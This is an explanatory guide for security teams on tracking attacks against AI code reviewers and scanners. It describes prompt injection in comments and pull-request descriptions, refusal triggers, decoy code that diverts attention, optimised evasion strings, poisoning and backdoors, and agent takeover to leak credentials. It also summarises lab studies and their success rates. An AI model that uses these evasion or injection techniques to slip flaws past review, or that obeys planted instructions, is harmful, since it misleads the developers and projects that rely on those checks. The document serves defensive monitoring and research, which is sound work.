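# Monitoring for new attacks on AI code-analysis tools: which sources to follow and how to tell lab results from real use

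## AI code-analysis tools, the attacks on them, and what monitoring means

An AI code-analysis tool is a product or pipeline that uses a machine-learning model to read code and report vulnerabilities, malware or review comments. These tools work alongside older scanners that apply fixed rules, such as GitHub's CodeQL, which builds a representation of a program and queries it for vulnerability patterns. GitHub's AI scanner covers languages that CodeQL does not, such as PHP, and also looks for flaws in business logic, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*. Part of the demand for AI tools comes from AI-written code. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by the security vendor ArmorCode, cited by Help Net Security, 40% chose the volume of AI-written code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge.

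Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of making learned models fail through inputs or training data that an attacker has chosen. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. A security team cannot read them all, and most describe experiments rather than real attacks. The team needs to know which attacks people use outside the laboratory and which would work on the tool it runs.

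### From pull request to verdict

Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer, is a good example because GitHub documents it in some detail. It reads pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. GitHub's *Application card* lists four steps, from input to formatted output. The path below adds a fifth step, what happens after the output, because attackers care about that too.

1. A pull request arrives. Someone assigns Copilot as a reviewer, or a setting triggers the review automatically. The tool leaves out some file types, among them log files, SVG images and dependency files such as package.json.
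2. The tool builds a prompt. It joins the changed code to the title and description of the pull request and to any custom instructions that the project keeps. GitHub's own standing instructions, the layer that engineers call the system prompt, frame the task.
3. A large language model reads the prompt. It can also draw on the rest of the repository (the project's stored files) and on outside systems such as issue trackers, through connectors called MCP servers.
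4. The model writes a response. Software parses it into comments on particular lines, suggested changes and an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve.
5. The pipeline acts. By default Copilot's approval does not count towards the approvals that a project requires before a merge. Owners can switch that on, in a feature still in public preview, and then GitHub treats it like a colleague's approval.

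Small details in this path change who can attack it, such as which branch Copilot reads custom instructions from. In its product overview, GitHub states that Copilot reads them from the head branch, the version of the project that contains the proposed changes. In its usage guide, GitHub names the base branch, the version that the changes would merge into. Anyone who can get a pull request reviewed can also write some of the reviewer's instructions if the overview is right, but not if the usage guide is. GitHub may have changed the behaviour and updated only one page, or one page may be wrong. A team can check this harmlessly by adding an instruction on a branch that asks for the review in Spanish and seeing what language comes back.

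A second GitHub product also scans pull requests, but its exposure to attack is quite different. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the scanner ignores custom instruction files, and its findings cannot block a merge. It also skips pull requests from forks, the copies of a project from which strangers usually contribute. This keeps text in those pull requests away from the model, but it also leaves the strangers' code unscanned.

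### Where each attack enters

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a model learns from, before any pull request exists. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on the security of AI for code, describes the aim as a detector that systematically misses particular kinds of vulnerability. For example, an attacker might add flawed login code, labelled as safe, to a public dataset. In the backdoor variant, the model fails only when a chosen pattern appears, so the attacker has to control both some training data and the code the model later reads.

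In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the code being analysed so that the model misses something it would otherwise report. Unlike an altered photograph, the altered program must still do what the attacker wants, so the usual edits don't change its behaviour. They include renaming variables, rewriting a passage in an equivalent form, and adding dead code, which never runs. For example, an attacker might disguise a function that steals passwords by using the function and variable names of a date formatter.

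Indirect prompt injection is text placed in material a model will read, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. A simple example would be a code comment telling AI reviewers to report no problems. The text can be in anything that ends up in the prompt, including code comments, the pull request description and any document the model fetches. Microsoft (2026) found an example in a public repository inside an HTML comment, which browsers do not display but the model receives with the raw text.

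A refusal trigger is also text in the file being analysed, but it is meant to make the model's safety rules stop the analysis rather than to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker might put an irrelevant passage about weapons above the malicious code. The harm depends on how the pipeline handles a response with no verdict. A pipeline that holds the file for human review loses some time, but one that treats "no findings" as "clean" lets the malware through.

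A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An attacker can fill this window with extra text so that the dangerous part falls outside it or gets little attention, for instance by putting thousands of harmless lines ahead of a dozen dangerous ones. GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems "especially where changes are large or complex". This warning is about ordinary use, but an attacker can make a change large on purpose.

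Takeover targets the last step, where the tool acts. The attacker manipulates a tool that can run commands, read files or change a project into doing so on his behalf. For example, an issue report might lead a bot to read a password on the machine where it runs and then publish it. Microsoft demonstrated something close to this in its own lab against Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's tool for running its Claude model inside GitHub's automation service. The tool isolated shell commands from its credentials but did not apply the same isolation to file reading. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

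Microsoft recommends that no AI workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally. This rule of thumb helps in judging exposure. An attacker gains little by taking over a reviewer that can only post comments, but can still make it miss problems in the code.

### Monitoring as a loop

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, collected and assessed so that a defender can decide what to do. Monitoring produces it in a loop of five activities: deciding what the defender needs to know, collecting information, assessing it, acting on it, and revising.

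A team decides what it needs to know by looking at its own pipeline. A specific question, such as "Has anyone attacked a reviewer that takes instructions from the branch under review?", has a useful answer and suggests where to search, while "What are the new AI threats?" is too broad. The team then collects information from a handful of publications that could answer the question, such as research papers, vulnerability records, notices from the tool's maker and reports on malicious packages. Assessing these items means working out what each one proves, whether the tool in it resembles the team's own, how far to trust the publisher and which items to handle first. Acting may mean changing a setting, adding a test case or asking the vendor a question, but quite often the right action is just to file the item.

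Teams can easily neglect to update their descriptions of how their scanners work, and these products change fast. When GitHub announced AI detections on pull requests in July 2026, the feature required a Copilot licence and CodeQL's default setup (GitHub, *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests*, 2026). AI Scan, apparently the same feature under a new name, requires neither, according to its current documentation. A team still relying on a description from July would be assessing new attacks against an outdated version of the product.

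### Two questions and four grades of evidence

Assessing an attack means asking whether a real attacker has used the technique, and whether anyone has shown it to work and against what. These questions need separate answers because evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, draws similar lines for ordinary software flaws in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Under the criteria in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, security research and proofs of concept do not count as exploitation. CISA distinguishes attempted from successful exploitation but counts both, so a real attack qualifies even if it fails, for example because the target was not vulnerable or was a decoy.

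However, the catalogue will not cover most attacks on AI code-analysis tools. An entry needs a CVE record (a public entry with a unique number for one vulnerability in a product) and a clear remedy, such as an update. An attack that fools a model by renaming a variable may have neither. Four grades of evidence suit these attacks better. MITRE, which runs a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, has its own maturity labels.

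| Grade | Definition | Used by a real attacker? | Shown to work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab result | A measured attack success in an experiment set up by researchers | Not shown | Yes, on the models and data in the experiment |
| Proof of concept | A working demonstration against a real product by someone who is not a hostile attacker | Not shown | Yes, on that version and configuration |
| Sighting | The technique found in material that a real attacker made or used, whether or not it worked | Yes | Not shown |
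| Confirmed effect | Evidence that a tool in real use gave a wrong result or was taken over because of the technique | Yes | Yes, on that tool in real use |

The grades do not form a ladder. A sighting is no stronger than a lab result, since the two answer different questions.

Evidence that attackers are using a technique doesn't show that it works. In early 2026, researchers found a worm that the security company Socket traced to at least 19 malicious packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. Socket named the campaign SANDWORM_MODE. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a module that connected AI coding assistants to a false tool provider, with hidden instructions to collect keys and passwords from the victim's machine. These assistants write code rather than inspect it, but the injection works on the same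 principle as one against a code-analysis tool. A real attacker built and shipped the technique, but the article gives no instance of an assistant following the instructions.

The same worm carried an engine that used a language model to rewrite the worm's code by renaming variables, inserting junk and making other edits. The engine was not yet turned on in the packages that Socket found. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark accuracy of vulnerability detectors often collapses under simple changes such as these, which preserve a program's behaviour. Neither finding shows that attackers have beaten AI scanners in the field. The experiments measured how well models find vulnerabilities in test sets, whereas the worm's engine was meant to hide malware from any detector. The lab results also don't show whether attackers will use such edits, particularly when cruder methods still work.

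A scanner can miss malware even when the attacker has not tried to evade it. In ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, researchers at the security company Aikido report that four npm packages carrying a known worm passed the registry's new automatic malware scan. The attacker had not disguised the payload, which had the same hash (the digital fingerprint scanners use to recognise a known file) as one that had circulated in May. Alerts can also be missing for budget reasons. GitHub notes that AI Scan produces no findings once an organisation has used up its AI credits. Confirming that an evasion technique worked requires tying the wrong result to it, ideally by running the same tool on the same file with the suspect text removed.

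One publication can also contain evidence of several grades. The Microsoft article reports injection attempts found in public repositories, which are sightings if the people who wrote them were hostile, and a lab demonstration against Anthropic's product, which is a proof of concept. A third case falls between these grades. Someone opened an issue in a fork of a large documentation project and got an AI bot to add hidden malicious code to a page and propose the change for merging. Microsoft believes that the person was using the fork to test attacks before "disclosing or exploiting them", so this could have been an attacker or a researcher. The cautious entry is "shown to work on a test copy, intent unknown" rather than a confirmed effect.

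Teams that wait for strict proof of exploitation will often act late. Jericho (2024) argues in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* that CISA's high standard of proof makes its catalogue lag behind mass exploitation of some flaws, which puts organisations that rely on it alone at a disadvantage. The lag is probably worse for AI code-analysis tools, because when an attack makes a tool report nothing, the result looks the same as a clean review. A sighting of an attack on a similar tool is therefore reason enough for a team to test its own, even if there is no known victim.

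## Conference papers: the route of two attacks on code-analysis models

Most lab results about fooling AI code-analysis tools reach the public as conference papers. Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, where other fields would use journals. Authors submit a full paper, a committee of researchers reviews it, and the conference publishes accepted papers around the time of the talks. Many authors also post a free version, called a preprint, before the conference. The histories of two attacks, EaTVul and Flashboom, show how long this process takes and how useful the reported numbers are by the time a defender reads them.

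### EaTVul: a few lines that do nothing

*EaTVul* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on detectors that estimate how likely a function is to be vulnerable. The attacker leaves the vulnerable code unchanged and adds a few lines of dead code, chosen to make the detector classify the function as safe. In the paper's opening example, a detector classified a function as vulnerable with 93.2% confidence before the attack and as not vulnerable with 87.4% confidence after it.

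To choose the lines, the attacker trains a stand-in detector on public vulnerability data and finds which ordinary pieces of code push its output towards "safe". ChatGPT then writes snippets of under eight lines containing those pieces, and a search program picks the best combination. The attacker uses ChatGPT only to write the snippets, but someone skimming a conference programme could easily take it for the target, because the paper's subtitle calls the attack "ChatGPT-based".

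The main targets were AST-EVD, Asteria and LineVul, three research detectors from 2020 to 2022. With a single snippet, the attack succeeded on 34% to 76% of the vulnerable functions, depending on the detector and the dataset. With four snippets, the range was 86% to 100%, and 12 of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset reached 100%. The attack also targeted CodeBERT and CodeGen-2B, two language models that are small by today's standards. With three snippets, it succeeded on 83% to 88% of the 20 functions ranked most vulnerable.

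Some of the perfect scores probably rest on very few cases. The dataset from the Asterisk project contains 102 vulnerable functions, and the authors set aside 15% of their data for testing, so the test set would include only about 15 of them. The authors also assume that the attacker's training data overlaps with the detector's, which they concede may not hold in practice. They also concede that a system that filters its inputs or combines several models could be much harder to fool.

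### Flashboom: drawing the model's attention elsewhere

*Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Flashboom, an attack on general-purpose language models used to audit code. These models use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of their input. Flashboom adds code that draws much of this weight, leaving less for the real flaw. In an early handmade version, the decoy was a second vulnerability together with its fix. GPT-4o reported that the decoy had been fixed and missed the real flaw. The researchers then wrote a program that searches large code collections for the functions that attract the most attention.

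They tested five open models and GPT-4o. The main test set held 128 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), all with known flaws. The table gives the results for the open models. A model counts as blinded when it reported some vulnerability before the attack and none after. The number of contracts flagged before the attack is calculated from the published rates and counts.

| Model | Contracts flagged before the attack | Blinded by Flashboom | Blinded by harmless-sounding names alone |
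|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 27 | 26 (96.3%) | 70.4% |
| Gemma | 118 | 98 (83.1%) | 1.7% |
| Mistral | 128 | 58 (45.3%) | 0% |
| MixtralExpert | 128 | 35 (27.3%) | 5.5% |
| Phi | 127 | 22 (17.3%) | 2.4% |

The 96.3% in the paper's abstract therefore comes from the weakest of the five detectors, which had flagged a problem in only 27 of the 128 contracts before the attack. The other four had high detection counts, but before each audit the researchers showed the model the original contract with its flaw named and explained. They did this to make the attack harder, which makes its successes more impressive. But it also means that the "before" column is weak evidence of how well these models audit code they have not seen.

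Flashboom's advantage over cruder methods depends on the programming language. On a set of C and C++ code, it blinded Mistral in 78.2% of cases, compared with 77.0% for renaming functions and variables. On Python code, renaming worked slightly better than Flashboom against CodeLlama.

The authors could not compute attention inside GPT-4o, so they tried 15 decoys that had worked best on the open models. The best result was 54.8%, and 11 of the 15 decoys were below 4%. An attacker needs only one decoy that works but would have to find out which one, and the paper gives no way to predict it.

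The authors also tested GitHub Copilot, which then used GPT-4o. In one contract they describe in detail, Copilot first reported seven problems, including the real one. After the attack, it reported ten but missed the real one. By the grades used here, this is a proof of concept, though the evidence is limited. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one before-and-after comparison can't rule out that Copilot would have missed the flaw on a second try without the attack.

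### How long the route took

| Step | EaTVul | Flashboom |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a vendor | None mentioned (research models) | November 2024 |
| Preprint | July 2024 | None known |
| Acceptance | Not stated on the USENIX page | March 2025 |
| Talk and proceedings | August 2024 | May 2025 |
| Code | Linked in the preprint | Linked in the final paper |

The EaTVul preprint appeared about one month before Liu and colleagues presented the paper at USENIX Security. The full delay between developing the attack and presenting it was longer, because the preprint was already the finished paper and LineVul, the newest of the three main targets, was already two years old.

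*Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West* appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) on 12 May 2025. GitHub had known about the attack for six months by then, four before the paper was accepted and two after. Its security team recognised the findings within four days and assigned two senior managers to the problem. When the authors asked again after acceptance, GitHub was still working on a fix. A Copilot customer who relied on conference papers would have learned of the weakness six months after GitHub did, and GitHub had still not announced a fix.

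A more recent paper, *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint on 24 August 2025, six months before Bernstein presented it at the NDSS symposium in February 2026. The attack hides a small deliberate bug in a familiar routine, such as one for finding prime numbers. A model that recognises the routine tends to treat it as the usual version and miss the bug. Bernstein and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers in August 2025, and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper. Anyone following preprints could have tested for this weakness as early as most of the vendors could.

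### What an old result is worth

There is no known retest of EaTVul or Flashboom on models released in 2025 or 2026. Later papers, including *CoTDeceptor* (2025) and *ALIBI* (2026), cite Flashboom, but they may only mention it as related work. A retest would have a results table that names both the old attack and a current model. Gong, Zhang and colleagues got vulnerable code past AI reviewers running on the newer models Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026), but they used a different method and compared it with attacks that use text and comments.

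EaTVul's percentages are therefore about two years old and Flashboom's about a year and a half, which makes them poor estimates of what would happen to a current tool. Flashboom's success varied from 17% to 96% between models of the same period, so there is little reason to expect any of these figures to carry over to a successor. EaTVul's result applies almost directly to a small classifier trained on public vulnerability data, because such a classifier is close to the models in the experiment. For a reviewer built on a large language model, EaTVul is only a reason to suspect that irrelevant code could change the verdict.

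A team can easily check that suspicion without attack code. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding functions picked at random made Gemma miss flaws in 24% of cases and CodeLlama in 33%. The team can take a file with a flaw that its tool reliably reports, add some unrelated harmless functions and run the tool several times on both versions. If the tool stops reporting the flaw in the longer version, it is easy to distract, whether or not the 2025 decoys would work on it.

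Li and colleagues also suggest defending against decoys by hiding one function at a time and auditing the rest, so that a decoy is absent from at least one pass. This takes many more model calls and fails if the attacker has scattered several decoys around the file. Hiding code can also remove context that the model needs to recognise the real flaw.

### Where such papers appear, and when

Wu and colleagues surveyed preprints and papers from security, machine-learning and software-engineering conferences. No single conference covers the subject, because researchers in each field study different questions about the same tools.

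Security conferences focus on what an attacker could do. Their papers usually set out what the attacker knows and controls, and often report vendors' replies, which makes them the most useful for monitoring. The four main conferences are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. They also publish work on building better detectors. For example, Shao and Ding (2024) gave a talk on detectors that miss how functions call one another, at the same USENIX symposium as EaTVul.

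Papers at machine-learning conferences focus on the model itself. A paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR may explain why models fail under small changes to their input but never mention code review. IEEE SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, is more relevant to defenders. Teams short of time can limit themselves to a keyword search of the three larger conferences.

Software engineers mostly want to know how well a tool works in development. *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), for instance, had a seven-minute slot in a session on AI and security at ICSE, the largest software engineering conference. FSE, ASE and ISSTA publish similar work. They also include papers on attacks, but Wu and colleagues found that measures of robustness appear only sporadically in research on vulnerability detection. These conferences are a better source for a tool's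 ordinary failure rate, which a team needs before it can tell whether an attack made things worse.

Practitioner meetings such as Black Hat and DEF CON choose talks from proposals, and many speakers publish slides rather than a full paper. Speakers at these meetings are more likely to work on products that people use. Slides from Black Hat (2025) present Unsafe Code Lab, a collection of realistic vulnerable code in which every flaw passes code review and comes with an exploit scenario. The collection could supply test files for the check described above, although it isn't an attack on AI tools.

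The months below are typical, and a team should confirm them each year on the conference's site. Lists of accepted papers are more useful than the meetings because a team needs only a title to search for a preprint.

| Conference | Usual month | Accepted papers or programme usually visible |
|---|---|---|
| NDSS | February | December to January |
| IEEE SaTML | March or April | Around January |
| ICSE | April or May | Around January |
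| ICLR | April or May | Late January (submissions are public from the autumn) |
| IEEE S&P | May | March to April |
| FSE | June or July | Spring |
| ICML | July | May |
| USENIX Security | August | June to July |
| Black Hat USA, DEF CON | August | May to July |
| ISSTA | Varies, June to October | One to three months before |
| ACM CCS | October or November | August to September |
| ASE | September to November | August to September |
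| NeurIPS | December | Late September |
| Black Hat Europe | December | October to November |

For 2026, the NDSS paper by Bernstein and colleagues is the one to read first, because its targets are the kind of language model now used for code review.

### Does peer review show that an attack matters in practice?

Acceptance at a selective conference doesn't show that an attack threatens real tools. IEEE S&P publishes a summary of the reviewers' opinions with each paper. Flashboom's reviewers accepted it for its novelty, extensive experiments and possible security implications, but they also listed six concerns, the first of which was practical impact. One reviewer doubted that attacking code-analysis models matters much when research suggests they are not very good at finding vulnerabilities. Others thought that the added code might arouse suspicion, that the attention-based explanation looked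 ad hoc, and that the attack worked inconsistently, particularly on GPT-4o.

The review did improve the evidence. In response, the authors ran a study in which 36 developers looked for anything in the code that might mislead Copilot. None suspected the Flashboom code, but most spotted cruder tricks such as false comments. The reviewers also pressed the authors to release their code, which lets others repeat the work.

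However, the authors answered the concern about practical impact with a paragraph about adoption, including Copilot's 1.3 million paying users. That figure shows how many people a working attack could affect, but it doesn't add to the evidence from the Copilot test. No reviewer mentions running the attack on a product in the published concerns, and reviewers seldom do this. They judge a manuscript, usually unpaid and alongside other work. Some conferences have a separate committee that tries out the authors' code, but it normally checks whether the paper's results can be repeated on the paper's own models.

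Reviewers also miss some errors in the numbers. The EaTVul abstract claims a success rate above 83% whenever the attacker uses more than two snippets, but the paper's results include a case with three snippets and a success rate of 78%. Flashboom gives 28 of 36 developers as 75%, but the correct figure is 78%. Both errors are small and don't change the conclusions, but news articles and vendors' slides are likely to copy these figures.

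Peer review is decent evidence that a method is new and that the experiment was sensible. A team still has to find out whether the attack would work on its own tool. If the conference publishes the reviewers' concerns, they are a good guide to what to test. Conferences also prefer new methods, so a paper that only reran Flashboom on this year's models would struggle to get into the kind of conference that published the original, even though it would be very useful to defenders.

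## Preprints: studies that disagree about deceptive code comments

Most computer scientists post their preprints on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators check that a paper is on topic but don't review its experiments. Readers have to judge the experiments themselves, which is harder when preprints seem to contradict each other. Five preprints posted between December 2025 and July 2026 tested whether misleading comments, names or descriptions make language models miss vulnerabilities. One found almost no effect, while another found that small edits could hide at least 87% of the flaws that five of its six models had detected. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers let the attacker do and what they asked the model to do.

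### Comments that changed very little

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested whether a false comment next to a vulnerability can make an AI reviewer overlook it. Cloudflare has also tested this with similar comments. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and made eight variants of the comments while keeping the executable code the same.

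| Comments in the code | Samples |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Accurate, with warnings about the vulnerability | 100 |
| Neutral, with no mention of security | 100 |
| Subtly wrong about what the code does | 100 |
| False assurances, such as an invented security review | 100 |
| Detailed fake sign-off by named reviewers | 30 |
| Long comments on harmless code and a brief dismissal at the flaw | 30 |
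| False safety argument that cites real standards | 30 |

Five commercial models reviewed all the variants under three sets of instructions. Three open-weight models reviewed only the versions with no comments and those with false assurances. This came to 9,366 evaluations. The table compares those two versions under an ordinary request to find vulnerabilities. "Lost" means the model detected the flaw without comments and missed it with them, and "gained" means the reverse.

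| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, false assurances | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
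| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Thornton summarises the effect as "−5% to +4%" and calls these changes in the detection rate, but they are changes in the miss rate, so a negative number means detection improved. Detection rose by five points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and fell by about four for Sonar Pro. None of the eight changes was statistically significant. Together, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53, which is better evidence against a large effect than any single result.

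The models' ordinary failures were a bigger problem. When the code had no comments, the commercial models missed 4% to 11% of the flaws and the open ones missed 28% to 47%. Four of the five commercial models missed a login check whose running time leaks information.

Changing the instructions did seem to help. The commercial models lost 14 detections to false assurances under the ordinary request, but only 4 when told to treat comments as untrusted. Any team that can edit its tool's instructions can easily make this change.

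Thornton then tried four defences on four of the commercial models, in another 4,646 evaluations. Running a rule-based scanner first and asking the model to verify its findings worked best, recovering 47% of the flaws the models had missed. Reviewing the code twice, with and without comments, recovered 35%, and removing the comments recovered 30%. Warning the model about suspicious comments recovered none, which Thornton takes as a sign that deception hadn't caused those misses.

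The scanner result probably overstates how well the defence works. Thornton had already confirmed that scanners of the same kind could detect every sample, so the benchmark contains no flaws that only a language model could find. The evidence for the advice against removing comments is also weak. It comes mainly from DeepSeek Chat, whose detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when the comments were removed. But the model had also scored 89% on the original uncommented code, and the rise to 93% with comments wasn't significant.

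Thornton, the study's only author, wrote the samples, the attacks and the scoring rules. The samples are mostly 15 to 60 lines long and simpler than production code. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never revised them after seeing a model's answer, though a real attacker might.

The scoring could have hidden some successful attacks. A program counted a flaw as detected if the model's response contained a keyword for it. Some of the false comments name the vulnerability they deny, so a model that repeated the denial could get credit for a detection. These errors can occur only when the comments are present, so they don't quite cancel out in a comparison with uncommented code, although Thornton argues that they do because the keywords are the same in both cases. A check of 14 responses to the more elaborate comments found one such error, but the sample is too small to show how common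 they are.

### What "not significant" leaves open

Suppose a model reviews 100 samples, first without the comments and then with them, and the second review loses 7 detections and gains 2. Detection has fallen by five percentage points. Thornton used McNemar's exact test, which ignores the 91 samples where nothing changed and calculates how likely fair coin tosses would be to split at least as unevenly as the other 9. Nine tosses have 512 equally likely outcomes, and 92 of them are at least as lopsided as 7 to 2, so the p-value is 92/512, or about 0.18. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

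The comments may still have had an effect. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from one more detection per 100 samples to eleven fewer. With 400 samples and the same proportions (28 detections lost and 8 gained), the p-value would be about 0.001.

Thornton regards five extra misses per 100 as the smallest effect that matters in practice, but the experiment was too small to detect it reliably. If comments made a model miss 5% of what it would otherwise detect and didn't help it detect anything new, an experiment with 100 samples would reach p < 0.05 only about 38% of the time. At a looser threshold of 0.10, the chance is about 56%, not the 80% Thornton estimates.

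The test was even weaker for the open models, because their answers changed more often in both directions. Llama gained 11 detections, so its result would have been significant only if it had also lost at least 24, a net drop of 13 points. Each model also reviewed each version only once, so nobody can tell how many of these changes would have happened on a second run with identical comments.

Thornton tested the elaborate comments least thoroughly, using only the first 30 samples, which happened to include no Java, the hardest of the three languages. Three models had already detected all 30 flaws without comments. Even if one of them still detected all 30 with the elaborate comments, the true rate at which those comments make it miss flaws could be almost 10%.

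So the study makes it unlikely that fixed, handwritten comments have a large effect, at least on the commercial models, but it doesn't rule out a loss of a few detections per 100.

### Larger effects from other edits

Wu and colleagues ran their own robustness tests for their December 2025 survey. They took C and C++ functions from a public dataset of real vulnerabilities and made six kinds of misleading edit, none of which relied on comments. Three kinds worked on every model: a name that makes a safe function sound vulnerable, a name that makes an unsafe one sound safe, and a call to an input-cleaning function that leaves the flaw in place. Relative to each model's score before the edits, accuracy fell by an average of 4.4% for GPT-4o, 14.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

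Some of the edits were meant to cause false alarms, so these figures are not evasion rates. The fake input-cleaning, probably the most useful of the six to an attacker, was tested on only 28 functions. The language models were also mediocre before the edits, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. UniXcoder, an older code model the researchers had trained on the same dataset, scored 0.85 and lost only 6.1% of its accuracy.

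Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, gave the attacker much more power. An algorithm used the internal workings of one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and only ten vulnerable functions to find strings of characters that pushed the model's answer towards "benign". The researchers then inserted the strings into 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions and tested other models on the modified functions. The strings went into five places: a variable name, a comment, two kinds of compiler directive that had no effect on the program, and a branch that never runs.

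| Model | Flaws detected before the attack | Of those, hidden by the comment | Of those, hidden by at least one of the five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 64.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 91.5% | 99.4% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 78.6% | 95.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 4.0% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 65.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 18.3% | 44.0% |

GPT-5-mini did best by a wide margin, but it flagged 54% of harmless functions, which would make it tiresome to use for screening code. The strings look like gibberish, and Sun and colleagues concede that a style checker might catch them. A much simpler trick, a comment that imitated the format of the detector's answer, worked 55% to 99% of the time. The researchers treat it as a weakness in how the detector handles its output and leave it out of the main results, but a team that built its own scanner should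 test for it.

Removing comments and compiler directives stopped three of the five edits but had no effect on those that used variable names or dead branches. This seems to conflict with Thornton's advice to leave comments in, but the comments in Thornton's study did little harm, so removing them could not help much. Reviewing the code both with and without comments is safer if a team can afford twice as many model calls.

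*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI review agents would approve pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities. The researchers reversed 150 real security fixes from open-source projects and submitted each reversal with 15 different deceptive descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano first reviewed all 2,250 combinations, and the researchers kept the 1,062 that at least one of them approved. Eight review agents, including those two, then judged this harder set. The agents could inspect the changes and search the project, but their instructions never mentioned security.

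Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 kept high rejection rates across the main types of pull request description. Weaker agents' rejection rates dropped below 35% when the description claimed that someone had already approved the change or that other software required it. Claims that an agent could check against the code were less effective. GPT-5.4-nano often pointed out when a description mentioned new tests that the pull request didn't contain, but it had no way to check a claim about an earlier review that the attacker had invented.

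The effect of the description is clearest in GLM-5. Of the changes it approved when the description claimed an earlier approval, it rejected over 80% when the same code had other descriptions. Some of that difference may be chance, since each agent judged each pull request only once.

These rejection rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed, because the filter removed the pull requests that both of the first two models had rejected. That more or less guaranteed low scores for those two models. All 15 descriptions are also deceptive, so the benchmark can show which lies work best but not how they compare with a plain description of the same change.

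### Why the results differ

Thornton's tests and Melo and colleagues' SEVRA-BENCH both included invented approvals. These had no clear effect on the weaker models in Thornton's tests but were among the most effective tricks against weaker agents in SEVRA-BENCH. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. Thornton's models looked for vulnerabilities, which they could do from the code alone. The SEVRA-BENCH agents had to decide whether to approve a change, which also meant judging whether the project wanted it, and a real earlier approval would be relevant to that decision.

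The type of edit also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro had equal losses and gains with Thornton's comments, but it had the largest drop in the tests by Wu and colleagues. A model can ignore a comment, but it has to read function names and calls to understand the code. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also used different programming languages and samples.

**What the attacker knows.** GPT-4o was the most robust model in Wu and colleagues' tests but lost 87% of its detections in Sun and colleagues' tests. The two teams used versions released about three months apart, which can hardly explain the gap. The 87% figure comes from using optimised strings and counting an attack as successful if any of five edits worked. In a direct comparison using comments, random text hid 13.2% of detected flaws and optimised text hid 91.5%.

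Access to the target model helps attackers even more. Variable names that the algorithm found on the smaller Qwen model worked against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 26.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for names it found on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself. Flashboom's decoys also came from open models and transferred unevenly to GPT-4o. It is therefore easier to prepare attacks against a tool that runs on a model with public weights, so a team should ask its vendor which model the tool uses.

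**The studies differ in how many tries the attacker gets.** No single edit hid more than 28.1% of GPT-5-mini's detections, but 44.0% were hidden by at least one of the five edits. An attacker who sees the reviewer's comments can also keep revising the code until the tool no longer flags it. In *ALIBI*, posted in July 2026, an adaptive attacker had high success against four detectors. Thornton gave the attacker one attempt, as did Melo and colleagues. That suits a tool whose verdicts outsiders never see, but public projects usually show the review to whoever opened the pull request.

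**The age and size of the model** may explain some of the disagreement, though age is the weakest of these explanations. Newer models often did better; GPT-5-mini, for example, did better than GPT-4o. But the older open models Thornton tested were no more susceptible to comments than Claude Opus 4.6, and several of the weak agents in SEVRA-BENCH ran on models from 2026. Those models were smaller or cheaper, the kind a vendor might choose to keep down the cost of reviewing every pull request.

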